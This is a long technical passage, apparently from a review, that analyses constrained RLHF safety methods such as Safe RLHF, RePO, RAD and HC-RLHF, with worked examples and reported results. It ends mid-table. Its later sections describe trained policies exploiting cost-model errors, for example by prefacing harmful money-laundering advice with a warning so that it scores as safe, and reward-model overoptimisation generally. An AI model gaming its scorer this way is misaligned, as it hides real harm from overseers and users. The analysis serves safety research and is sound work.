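The exponential factor depends on the cost model's score, not the actual harm. If the cost model scores a harmful answer −5 and a refusal −4, and their rewards are equal, the ideal policy with λ = 1 and β = 0.1 weights the harmful answer about 22,000 times as heavily as the refusal. The same factor that suppresses correctly scored harms therefore also amplifies harms that the cost model scores as safe.

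The formula also applies to every possible response at once, but in practice the policy learns directly only from the responses it generates. If a harmful answer never appears during training, its probability changes only because training on other answers changes the parameters they share. This indirect effect may be strong, since a policy that learns to refuse one request for a weapon will probably refuse similar ones. But it does not have to follow the exponential formula, and it is likely to be weakest for outputs unlike any in the training batches.

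The average costs and unsafe rates that Peng and colleagues report show how far real models remain from the ideal. They tested models on the prompts of the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, which comes from the same collection as the training prompts, and scored the responses with the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF. Their Safe RLHF baseline for Alpaca-7B was Beaver-v1. For Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama3.2-3B, they trained the baseline themselves with a threshold of 0. They also tested SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and then for safety. The figures are from the February 2025 version of their paper.

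| Model | Average cost | Unsafe rate (cost model) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 6.24 | 56.01% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.42% |
| Alpaca-7B with SACPO | −8.32 | 19.28% |
| Llama3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning | 7.51 | 58.41% |
| Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.26% |
| Llama3.2-3B with SACPO | 4.12 | 46.27% |

Both Safe RLHF models have average costs far below 0, yet one gives a harmful response to about one prompt in eleven and the other to almost one in four. The safe responses must have very low costs to offset the harmful ones. For instance, if the Llama model's harmful responses average +10, its safe ones average about −12.

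These figures show that a low average cost can coexist with many harmful responses, but not that the average constraint caused them. For the Llama baseline, Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80, so the penalty on cost never vanished. With their β of 0.05, even λ = 1 would cut a response's odds by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million, for each extra point of cost. Under the ideal policy, a harmful answer could then remain likely only if its lead in reward was about as large as its extra cost, or if the starting model gave safe answers almost no probability. Some of the 23.26% may be such cases, but incomplete training more likely explains most of them, because the run made only one pass through the prompts with small, clipped updates. A stricter constraint would not necessarily have removed these responses in the same amount of training.

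The same cost model guided the training and judged the responses, so the policies may have learned to produce harmful responses that it misses. GPT-4o rated a much larger share of the same baselines' responses unsafe than the cost model did, though mostly on other prompts. Peng and colleagues also generated only one response per prompt, which is enough to estimate a rate of 9% or 23% but gives almost no information about outputs that occur once in 100,000 tries.

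A moderately lower threshold would not have ruled out either Safe RLHF model. On these test prompts, both would have met a threshold of −6, compared with the −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds.

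## Replacing the average with a stricter bound

Even with a lower threshold, very safe responses can offset harmful ones, so several groups have changed the quantity that the constraint limits. They keep most of Safe RLHF's components, including the reward model, the cost model and the weight λ. Their experiments used open models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and many of their safety figures come from the same cost models used in training.

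### Rectifying each cost before averaging

Peng and colleagues set every negative cost to zero before taking the average, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. In the earlier example, costs of −10 and +5 met a threshold of 0, but the rectified costs of 0 and 5 average 2.5, which exceeds it.

A rectified cost is never negative. Its average can therefore be zero only if every response the policy can give has a cost of zero or less, which is the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues had set aside. Written this way, the constraint is an average again, and reinforcement learning can estimate it from samples. With C⁺ for the rectified cost, Peng and colleagues prove that the per-response problem is equivalent to

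min over policies, max over λ > 0, of [−E[R] + β · KL + λ · E[C⁺]].

If a policy has no chance of giving a harmful response, the last term is zero for every λ. Otherwise, E[C⁺] is positive and the bracketed expression grows without bound as λ grows, so the policy cannot attain the minimum.

With any finite λ, training can make harmful responses rarer but can't eliminate them, and how rare they become depends on λ. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the dangerous answer (reward 3, cost 2) instead of the refusal (reward 0, cost −2) from the earlier example, with β at 1 and a reference model that gives each half the time.

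| λ | Plain cost | Rectified cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| 5 | About 1 in 24 million | 0.09% |
| 10 | Practically never | About 1 in 24 million |

At any given λ, the rectified cost suppresses the dangerous answer less, because the refusal's cost of −2 now counts as 0. The rectified version is still stricter, because every dangerous answer raises λ further. With the plain cost and a threshold of 0, λ stops at 0.75, where half the answers are dangerous.

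This is also why λ is no longer a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. Peng and colleagues also expect a per-response constraint to fail Slater's condition, and without that condition λ need not have a finite best value. In the example, suppose the policy gives the dangerous answer with a small probability p. Raising p slightly increases the objective by 3 + log((1 − p)/p) per unit of probability, while the penalty is 2λ. As p approaches zero, the gain exceeds any fixed penalty, so no finite λ brings p to zero.

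### How RePO trains

The method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), starts each step as Safe RLHF does, then splits the batch of scored responses into safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. For the safe responses, the update raises the reward and ignores the cost. For the unsafe ones, it uses Safe RLHF's combination of the two, (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

Peng and colleagues split the batch because rectifying the advantages that PPO uses would let some harmful responses go unpenalized. For example, a response with a cost of +5 has a negative cost advantage if the expected cost was +8, so it would receive no penalty.

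After each step, λ rises by a step size times the batch's average rectified cost, up to a cap. It never falls, so the penalty can't fade as it can in Safe RLHF. A permanently high λ is also less of a problem than it would be in Safe RLHF, because it affects only responses with a positive cost, and among safe responses training favours the more helpful ones.

Because of the split, the published update does not fully match the objective. Under the objective, a safe response benefits from avoiding the penalty, but the update weights it only by its reward. Suppose the policy gives the refusal and the dangerous answer half the time each, and the estimates of expected reward and cost are exact. The refusal's reward is 1.5 below the average, so its weight in the update is −1.5. The dangerous answer is 1.5 above the average reward and 2 above the average cost, so its weight is (1.5 − 2λ)/(1 + λ).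 This is higher than −1.5 until λ reaches 6, so below that value the update shifts probability towards the dangerous answer, even though the refusal is better under the objective once λ passes 1.5. If the policy gives the dangerous answer more than four times in seven, no λ is large enough to reverse the update.

This calculation leaves out the clipping, the KL penalty and the two scaling factors that RePO applies to reward and cost. It also covers only prompts where the harmful answer scores as more helpful. Refusals learned on other prompts may carry over to them, but they are the prompts that matter most for safety, and it would be useful to know how RePO does on them separately.

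### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the Safe RLHF baselines from the previous section, using the same test prompts and cost model. GPT-4 also judged safety, mostly on other prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Safe rate (cost model) | Safe rate (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
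| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

As measured by the cost model, RePO more than halved the unsafe rate on both models, from 9.42% to 3.92% and from 23.26% to 8.54%. Reward did not fall, as expected if training does not push safe answers to become more cautious.

RePO also reached lower average costs than Safe RLHF, although its objective doesn't reward costs below zero. On Alpaca-7B, the average was −13.85 for RePO and −12.50 for Safe RLHF. If harmful responses averaged +10 under both methods, then safe ones averaged about −14.8 under both, and the whole difference comes from the number of harmful responses.

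Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone, but RePO also differs in never lowering λ. The Llama comparison is better evidence than the one with Beaver-v1 because the same group trained both Llama models. The gap is also larger between the Llama models.

GPT-4 rated 28% of RePO's responses unsafe on Alpaca-7B and 31% on Llama3.2-3B. Because the prompts differed, these figures don't show that the cost model missed that many harms. RePO beats Safe RLHF by more than 20 points with GPT-4 as the judge, so the improvement isn't limited to the scorer used in training. RePO is still far from a policy that never gives a harmful answer.

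Rectification does little about very rare outputs. One response in 100,000 with a cost of +20 adds only 0.0002 to the average rectified cost, and it affects λ only if it appears in a batch. If a developer accepts a measured average of 0.01 as close enough to zero, the constraint allows one response with that cost in every 2,000. This is still far less than the 37.5% that the plain average allowed in the previous section's example.

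### Rectifying the average

Certifiable Safe-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, uses a fixed penalty that rectifies the cost only after averaging. With costs of −10 and +5 and a threshold of 0, the penalty would be 2.5λ under RePO and zero under this method.

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that enforcing it for each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all responses and make the optimisation brittle. RePO provides some evidence against this argument, since it penalises each harmful response in its batches and has successfully trained models of similar size.

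Their costs are probabilities of harm, so a safe response cannot score below 0 and can do little to offset a harmful one in the average. The limit on the average still has to be low. In their plots, a single response counts as safe if it scores below 0.5, but an average limit of 0.5 would allow nearly half the responses to be harmful.

"Certifiable" refers mainly to the earlier theorem that bounds how far the best policy can exceed the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover individual responses, or the average on attacks unlike the training prompts. Its proof assumes that the best policy within the threshold has an average reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, the required λ is twice the stated value. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty that training adds to the objective.

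A separate guarantee does apply to single responses. With best-of-N sampling, the system returns the candidate with the highest value of

R − λ · max(C − d, 0),

where d is the threshold. If at least one candidate is at or below the threshold, a large enough λ ensures that the chosen answer is no more than a small margin above it. This depends on the model offering a safe candidate. If half its answers to a prompt are harmful, ten independent samples will all be harmful about once in 1,000 tries. If a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) makes 95% of them harmful, all ten will be harmful 60% of the time.

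Pandit and colleagues tried this with N = 10 on 80 prompts. A human expert judged the chosen answer safe for 76 prompts with their policy and 49 with the Safe RLHF policy. For their policy's four unsafe answers, either no candidate was safe or the scores led to the wrong choice.

### What the fixed penalty adds

Comparing the finished policies could not separate the effects of the new penalty and the new cost model, but Pandit and colleagues also ran an ablation that changed one component at a time. Human evaluators judged the responses to prompts sampled from the group's own dataset.

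| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adjustable λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The penalty adds 6 points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. In theory, an adjustable λ and a large enough fixed penalty both bring the average down to the threshold, so the difference must come from how training proceeds or where it stops. The step size for λ could explain much of it. Violations can be several points on Safe RLHF's scale, but they are always below 1 on a probability scale. With λ at 1 and Safe RLHF's later step size of 0.04, a violation of 9 raises λ by 43%, while a violation of 0.3 raises it by about 1%. Unless Pandit and colleagues rescaled the step size, the adjustable λ was unlikely to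 work with the new classifier.

The size of the fixed penalty, λ, also matters. When Pandit and colleagues let λ vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, their classifier rated every response safe, but many had low rewards, including some that would otherwise have been both safe and useful. At the exact optimum, a large λ should reduce helpfulness only slightly, so the low rewards probably come from the jumps in the penalty during training.

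On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the classifier rated 14 of the new policy's responses unsafe, against 98 of Safe RLHF's. This comparison favours the new policy, which was trained against that classifier. Human evaluators comparing responses to 1,172 prompts gave it a smaller lead, and almost no lead over SACPO, which also aims at an average. They judged the new policy's response less harmful 554 times and SACPO's 509 times, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in six. The gains from the fixed penalty are therefore not evidence that a limit on the average is enough, or that a fixed penalty is the best way to enforce one.

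### Limiting the worst responses

A developer can also limit the upper end of the cost distribution instead of the average. The 90th percentile is the cost that 90% of a policy's responses do not exceed, and it is called the value-at-risk (VaR) at that level. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average cost of the worst 10% of responses.

The following policies give safe responses with a cost of −12 and harmful ones with a cost of +20. Only the harmful share differs.

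| Harmful share | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Average rectified cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.4 | +20 | 6 |
| 3% | −11.04 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | −11.997 | −11.97 | 0.002 |

All three meet an average limit of 0, but the first has a CVaR of +20 and fails a CVaR limit of 0. The second passes because, within the worst tenth, seven safe responses still offset three harmful ones. Averaging only the worst 10% of responses divides the largest permitted harmful share by ten, so the 37.5% from the previous section becomes 3.75%. For the worst 1%, it becomes 0.375%. Rectification allows no offsetting, but the rectified average in the third row is so small that it may go undetected during training.

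A narrower tail is harder to estimate. A batch of 128 responses has about 13 in its worst 10% and only one in its worst 1%, so a limit on the worst 1% would depend on one score per batch.

### Stochastic dominance

RAD, from Chittepu and colleagues, starts from a broader requirement than CVaR, called first-order stochastic dominance. The policy's cost must be no higher than the reference model's at every percentile, so the policy is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost level. This constrains the tail of the cost distribution as well as the average.

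Two cost distributions often cross, in which case neither dominates, so Chittepu and colleagues use a softer measure. At each percentile, they subtract the policy's cost from the reference model's cost and set any negative result to zero. They then average across percentiles, and the constraint requires this average to be at least 10.

They then let the developer weight the percentiles. Weighting them all equally gives the average cost, and putting equal weight on only the worst 10% gives CVaR. The weights can also rise gradually towards the worst responses. If the weights never decrease as the cost rises, the weighted average of a policy's costs is a spectral risk measure. A medical service might choose weights that rise more steeply than a general assistant's.

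As written, the constraint ignores the percentiles where the policy is worse than the reference model. Suppose all of the reference model's responses have a cost of 0, and the policy scores −12 on 99% of responses and +100 on the other 1%. The average gain is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which passes the bound of 10. With all the weight on the worst 10% of responses, nine tenths of that tail still score −12, so the gain is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which also passes. The policy's actual CVaR over that tail is −0.8, less than one point better than the reference model's, and its worst responses are far worse than any the reference model produced.

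The constraint can be looser than the plain average it is meant to replace. With the same reference model, a policy that scores −20 on 60% of responses and +20 on the other 40% has a measured gain of 12 and passes when the weights are equal. Its average cost is −4, so it would fail the limit of −10 that Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF. For any choice of weights, the true improvement in the weighted risk equals the gains minus the losses, so counting only the gains can never make the test harder.

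Chittepu and colleagues derive this decomposition. They guarantee that the risk falls by the required amount when "reverse violations vanish", meaning that the policy is nowhere worse than the reference model. They expect the losses to shrink towards zero as training converges. That may well happen, since training usually lowers harmful responses across the board, but the constraint doesn't require it. A developer could require it by limiting the losses too, or constrain gains minus losses directly. With weights on the worst 10%, constraining the difference is a CVaR limit.

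During training, RAD draws two responses per prompt, scores them and sorts the pooled scores to estimate the percentiles. It treats the comparison with the reference model as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, and adds a smoothing term so that the result has a usable gradient. Each response then receives a bonus, scaled by λ, for every percentile at or above its own cost where the policy beats the reference model. With CVaR weights, only the worst tenth of percentiles contribute bonuses, so all responses below the 90th percentile receive the same amount. This works a little like RePO, but with the dividing line at the policy's own 90th percentile instead of at zero.

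In the example with costs of −12 and +100, the bonuses discourage harmful responses because a response at +100 earns no bonus. But a response at +1 would earn none either, so the size of a positive cost makes no difference. Once the constraint is satisfied with room to spare, λ falls, as in Safe RLHF.

### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with seven weighting schemes, using three random seeds for each. On the BeaverTails test prompts, their cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. That cost model has no fixed zero point, so the comparisons between methods are more meaningful than the percentages.

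They also tested on HarmBench, a benchmark of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, which they did not use in training. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's response with Safe RLHF's and picked the less harmful one or declared a tie. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the seeds.

| Weighting | Safe responses (cost model) | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
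| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| VaR, 90th percentile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |

Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD as consistently safer than the baselines. The table supports this for the weightings that emphasize the tail, but the uniform and VaR versions did worse than Safe RLHF on average and varied a lot between seeds. The analysis of the constraint would suggest the uniform result, since with equal weights RAD's constraint is a looser version of the limit on the average.

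As intended, the CVaR version reduced the average cost of the worst 10% of responses. Its reduction relative to the starting model was about 1.7 times as large as Safe RLHF's. However, its average cost over all responses was somewhat higher than Safe RLHF's, and its responses had a lower win rate under the reward model.

On HarmBench, all seven versions clearly beat the starting model, but most of the gaps against Safe RLHF are within the variation between seeds. CVaR, the scheme with the best cost-model results, won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, a gap of less than 4 points with standard deviations of around 7. Only power weighting's lead is clearly larger than its spread, and three seeds are few for estimating a spread.

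The training algorithms also differed. RAD uses REINFORCE, which is simpler than the PPO used in Safe RLHF and needs no networks to estimate advantages. RAD ran on two graphics processors instead of four. Some of the difference in safety could come from the change of algorithm rather than from the constraint.

### A high-confidence bound on the average

Another weakness of the expected-cost constraint is that a finished model's measured average may be below the threshold by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with HC-RLHF, which applies the Seldonian framework, a set of principles for algorithms that must meet a constraint with a probability the user chooses. The user sets δ, the acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks the limit, and the algorithm may return "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

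HC-RLHF first sets some prompts aside. It trains a candidate model on the rest, then has the candidate answer the reserved prompts and scores the answers with the cost model. From those scores it calculates an upper bound on the true average, using Student's t-test:

upper bound = sample mean + t · (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of answers and t depends on δ and m. It returns the candidate only if the bound is at or below the threshold. With δ at 0.1, 1,000 answers and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is about 0.4 points. A sample mean of −0.5 would pass a threshold of 0, and a sample mean of −0.3 would not.

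To make passing the later test more likely, HC-RLHF trains under a pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus K standard deviations must not exceed the threshold. K is the sum of a margin for the small training batches, multiplied by 4, and a margin for the later test, multiplied by 2. With batches of 128, a test set of 4,000 and δ at 0.1, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the threshold is 0, the average cost in training must therefore be about −5 or lower.

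The standard deviation also changes how training treats individual responses. A response with cost C receives the usual penalty plus K(C − μ)²/(2S), apart from a constant, where μ is the current average and S the standard deviation. With μ at −10, S at 10 and K at 0.5, a response at +20 is 30 points above the average but counts as 52.5 points above it. Because of the square, extreme harms count more than in Safe RLHF, which puts some extra pressure on the tail during training, although the certificate doesn't measure the tail.

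In the main test of the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a threshold of 0 and δ at 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the threshold on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes out of 30 would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

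For the threshold sweep on Llama3.2-3B, the researchers trained on 72,000 prompts and reserved 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met the two lowest thresholds, which Safe RLHF missed. This would be expected, since HC-RLHF aims several points below its official limit, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with a lower threshold. GPT-4 compared responses from the two methods' Llama models on 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, and judged HC-RLHF's more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times.

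### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average cost on prompts drawn from the same distribution as the reserved ones. The researchers say it may weaken when users' prompts change, for instance when people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The guarantee also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples unless a few extreme scores dominate the average. Learned costs reach only the tens, so this seldom happens.

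A model that causes a rare harm can still easily pass the test. A test of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of missing an event that occurs once in 10,000 responses, and a test of 4,000 has a 67% chance. Even if the test includes the event, the effect on the result is small. If 999 responses score −12 and one scores +20, the sample mean is −11.97 and the upper bound is about −11.93. The model passes at any threshold above that bound, including every one that the researchers tried except −12.

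The guarantee also covers only one pass through the procedure. If a developer keeps retraining until some candidate passes, the chance of accepting a bad model rises. If ten candidates all break the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. If the developer instead goes back to the base model after "No Solution Found", the framework counts this as safe by definition, even though the base model may be more harmful than the rejected candidates.

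The framework can bound quantities other than the average cost. A developer could score each harmful response 1 and each safe one 0, and the same kind of test would then bound the share of responses that are harmful.

### Penalties graded by severity

Each of these methods either weights harmful responses by the size of their costs or ignores size. RePO penalizes a response forty times as heavily for a cost of 20 as for a cost of 0.5, even though cost is a poor measure of severity. Pandit and colleagues suggest severity scales as future work.

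A severity scale would let a developer penalise each response, with no threshold on an average. The policy would maximise the reward minus a penalty that is zero for safe responses, small for mild harms and large for grave ones. This is RePO's objective with a fixed λ and human severity grades in place of the rectified cost. Safe responses could not offset the penalty on harmful ones, and that penalty would not shrink when the average improved.

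The developer would then have to choose the penalties in units of reward. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for mild harms and 10 for grave ones, β is 0.1, and a harmful answer has a reward 3 points above the best safe answer. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy almost always gives the harmful answer when the harm is mild, because it still leads by 2 points, and almost never when the harm is grave, because it is 7 points behind. A penalty works as a prohibition only if it exceeds the largest lead in reward that a harmful answer can have, and a developer can't know that lead in advance for every prompt users might write.

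## What errors in the cost model do to the constraint

No matter how a developer grades the penalties for harm, they apply only to responses that the cost model rates as harmful. Every constraint described so far has this weakness, because each one limits scores that a cost model produces.

Let C be the cost model's score for a response, and C* the score that would exactly reflect the judgements of the whole pool of annotators. The difference, ε = C − C*, is the error, which is negative when the model underestimates harm. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

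E[C*] = E[C] − E[ε].

The constraint limits only E[C], the average cost that the cost model assigns. If that average is −3 and the model underestimates cost by 4 on average, the true average is +1, which is on the harmful side of zero.

All of these averages are over the trained policy's responses. A test set cannot give the average error, because annotators labelled its responses before that round of training began. The cost model in the third round of Safe RLHF classified about 86% of such responses correctly. Training then changed which responses the policy tended to produce, so the average error could change even though the cost model stayed frozen.

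### Missed harms and false alarms

Suppose 30% of a policy's responses are harmful, with a true cost of +20, and the other 70% are safe, with a cost of −8. The average cost is 6 − 5.6 = +0.4, which is above the threshold of 0, so the policy fails. Now suppose the cost model misses one harmful response in ten and scores it −8, like a safe one. Then 27% of responses score +20 and 73% score −8, so the measured average is −0.44 and the same policy passes.

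Each missed response changes the average twice, because its cost disappears and it earns the credit of a safe response. If the cost model misses a share q of harmful responses, the earlier limit on the harmful share becomes

p ≤ (a − d) / ((a + M)(1 − q)),

where safe responses average −a and recognised harmful ones average M. With a = 12, M = 20 and a threshold of 0, the limit rises from 37.5% to 41.7% if the model misses one harm in ten, and to 75% if it misses half.

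False alarms have the opposite effect. A policy with 5% harmful responses at +20 and the rest at −8 has a true average cost of −6.6. If the cost model scores two fifths of the safe responses +10, the measured average is +0.24 and the policy violates the constraint. λ then rises, and the policy has to give up whatever triggers the false alarms. In the earlier example of the novelist who asks about picking a lock, it would give up the harmless answer about calling a locksmith. All prompts share λ, so the increase also reduces the weight on helpfulness for every other prompt.

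The two kinds of error can cancel, so an average error near zero does not mean the constraint works as intended. A policy could give harmful answers that the scorer misses and withhold good answers that the scorer wrongly flags, even when the measured average is exactly right.

### How training exploits the errors

For a fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp((R − λC)/β) and rescales. Since the modeled cost C is the true cost C* plus an error ε, that factor includes exp(−λε/β), so underestimating a response's harm has the same effect as giving it extra reward.

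The effect on the average has a simple form if the errors are random. Suppose that, across the reference model's responses to a prompt, the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and have no relation to the reward or the true cost. The probability of an error ε is then proportional to exp(−ε²/2s²). Multiplying by exp(−λε/β) and completing the square gives, up to a constant,

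exp(−(ε + λs²/β)² / 2s²).

The errors follow the same bell curve, now centred on −λs²/β. With λ/β = 0.5 and s = 3, the average error moves from 0 to −4.5, so a measured average cost of −3 corresponds to a true average cost of +1.5.

True costs shift by the same rule. Suppose that true costs average 9.5 before training, with a standard deviation of 4, and that all responses have the same reward. At λ/β = 0.5, the true average falls by 0.5 × 16 = 8 points, to 1.5. The measured average falls by 0.5 × (16 + 9) = 12.5 points, to −3. About 64% of the measured improvement is real, and the rest comes from choosing responses whose costs the model underestimates.

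The formula overestimates the error at the settings developers use. With λ at 1, β at 0.1 and s at 3, it predicts an average error of −90, but learned scores run only to tens, and no real set of responses contains errors that large. Training also stops well short of the ideal policy. Purely random errors should do less damage than the formula suggests, because a network learns from patterns across thousands of samples and cannot memorise which individual responses were scored too low by chance.

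Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because the language model can learn the pattern. Pandit and colleagues quote an answer from the Safe RLHF policy that calls money laundering highly illegal, advises against it, and then suggests moving the money through a series of accounts. If a cost model scores such an answer as safer than it is because of the opening warning, training will favour more answers like it.

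In an invented example, three possible responses have equal rewards. The reference model gives a refusal 49.5% of the time (score −4), an openly harmful answer 50% of the time (score +5), and a harmful answer that opens with a warning 0.5% of the time. The last answer has a true cost of +5, but the cost model scores it −5.

| λ/β | Harmful share | Measured average cost | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
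| 0 | 50.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | −3.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 7.0% | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| 5 | 60.0% | −4.6 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 99.6% | −5.0 | +5.0 |

At first, a stronger penalty removes the openly harmful answers, making the policy much safer. Strengthening it further mainly replaces refusals with the disguised answer. The measured average keeps improving throughout. The last row corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0.1.

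### Why adjusting λ does not correct the errors

Training updates λ using only the measured average cost. As the policy moves towards responses whose cost the cost model underestimates, that average falls and λ falls with it, just as they would if the policy had become safer. The training record looks the same in both cases. The lower λ then weakens the penalty on harms that the cost model scores correctly.

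A developer who suspects errors in the cost model might lower the threshold, which raises λ. This helps when the errors are random. In the example with normal distributions, however, a true average of −3 requires λ/β of about 0.78, at which the measured average is about −10. The developer would have to set the threshold about seven points below the real target, and would need to know s to calculate that margin.

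With patterned errors, a lower threshold can make the policy worse. In the table, 2.7% of answers are harmful at a threshold of −3.9 and 60% at −4.6. A refusal scores −4, so the policy can meet a threshold below −4 only by giving the disguised answer often enough.

False alarms, where the cost model scores harmless answers as harmful, make the problem worse. If they keep the measured average cost above the threshold, λ keeps rising, and so does the pressure towards harms that the cost model underestimates. Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty in a way that caps the ratio replacing λ/β at 2/β, but with the published settings that cap is 20, twice the highest value in the table.

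### Stricter constraints use the same scores

RePO penalises each harmful response separately, but it relies on the cost model to identify them. If the cost model scores a harmful response below zero, RePO treats the response as safe, so the update rewards its helpfulness and ignores its cost. The response also adds nothing to the average that raises λ.

Rectifying the cost removes the credit for scores below zero, so in the table's example the disguised answer would have no advantage over a refusal, and its share would stay near 1% at any λ. This protection fails if the disguised answer also has a higher reward than the refusal. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 3 points multiplies its odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, and RePO applies no penalty to offset that.

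Limits on the worst 10% of responses fail in a similar way, because a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores at −8 is counted among the safe responses instead of in the tail. HC-RLHF's safety test adds a statistical margin, but the margin covers only chance variation in which prompts and responses are sampled. The proof in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* defines harm as the cost model's average score, which is what the test estimates. If the policy's measured average is −3 and its true average is +1.5, a larger test narrows the interval around −3.

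### Overoptimisation of reward models

Most of the experimental evidence on models exploiting their scorers concerns helpfulness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, so they could measure the true score at every stage. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

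The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score fitted

d(α − β′d) for best-of-n, and d(α − β′ log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β′ are constants fitted to each proxy model. The first curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the second at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked its prediction at n = 60,000, a stronger test than fitting a curve to data already in hand. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing.

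Gao and colleagues also derived how much of an apparent gain is real when a proxy equals the true score plus independent normal noise. The real fraction is the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the proxy, the same rule that gives 64% in the example above. Under this rule the true score rises whenever the proxy does, so, as they point out, the decline they measured must have another cause. Patterned errors like the disguised answer could be one.

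Methods that train directly on comparisons show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to such methods, including DPO, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's typical fitting error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Leaving out a separate cost model therefore does not prevent the problem in SACPO and PD-DPO, because the policy itself learns the errors in the harm rankings. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

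The newest work asks how far a given amount of data can support optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. If it also holds for cost models, collecting a hundred times as many harm comparisons, 300,000 instead of 3,000, would increase the achievable reduction in true cost by only about 25%. It also implies that a developer who allows more drift without collecting more data gains nothing and risks exploiting the scorer.

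A constraint can guard against overoptimisation. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposed using constraints to stop training from pushing a score past the point where higher values still mean better responses. Similarly, when λ falls in Safe RLHF after the policy meets the threshold, training stops pushing the cost lower. This limits exploitation of the cost model compared with a large fixed penalty, provided that the threshold lies in the range where the cost model is still reliable, which a developer cannot determine from the training scores.

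### Harm scorers on new responses and new prompts

Few studies have directly measured a cost model getting worse during training. Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on data from its own round. They report no test of the first cost model on responses from later policies, which would have measured the decline.

Pandit and colleagues had human experts check responses that two cost models had classified as safe. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts from their test data, using the Safe RLHF policy and their new policy, which they had trained against their own classifier.

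| Policy | Cost model | Responses passed as safe | Of these, harmful (human experts) |
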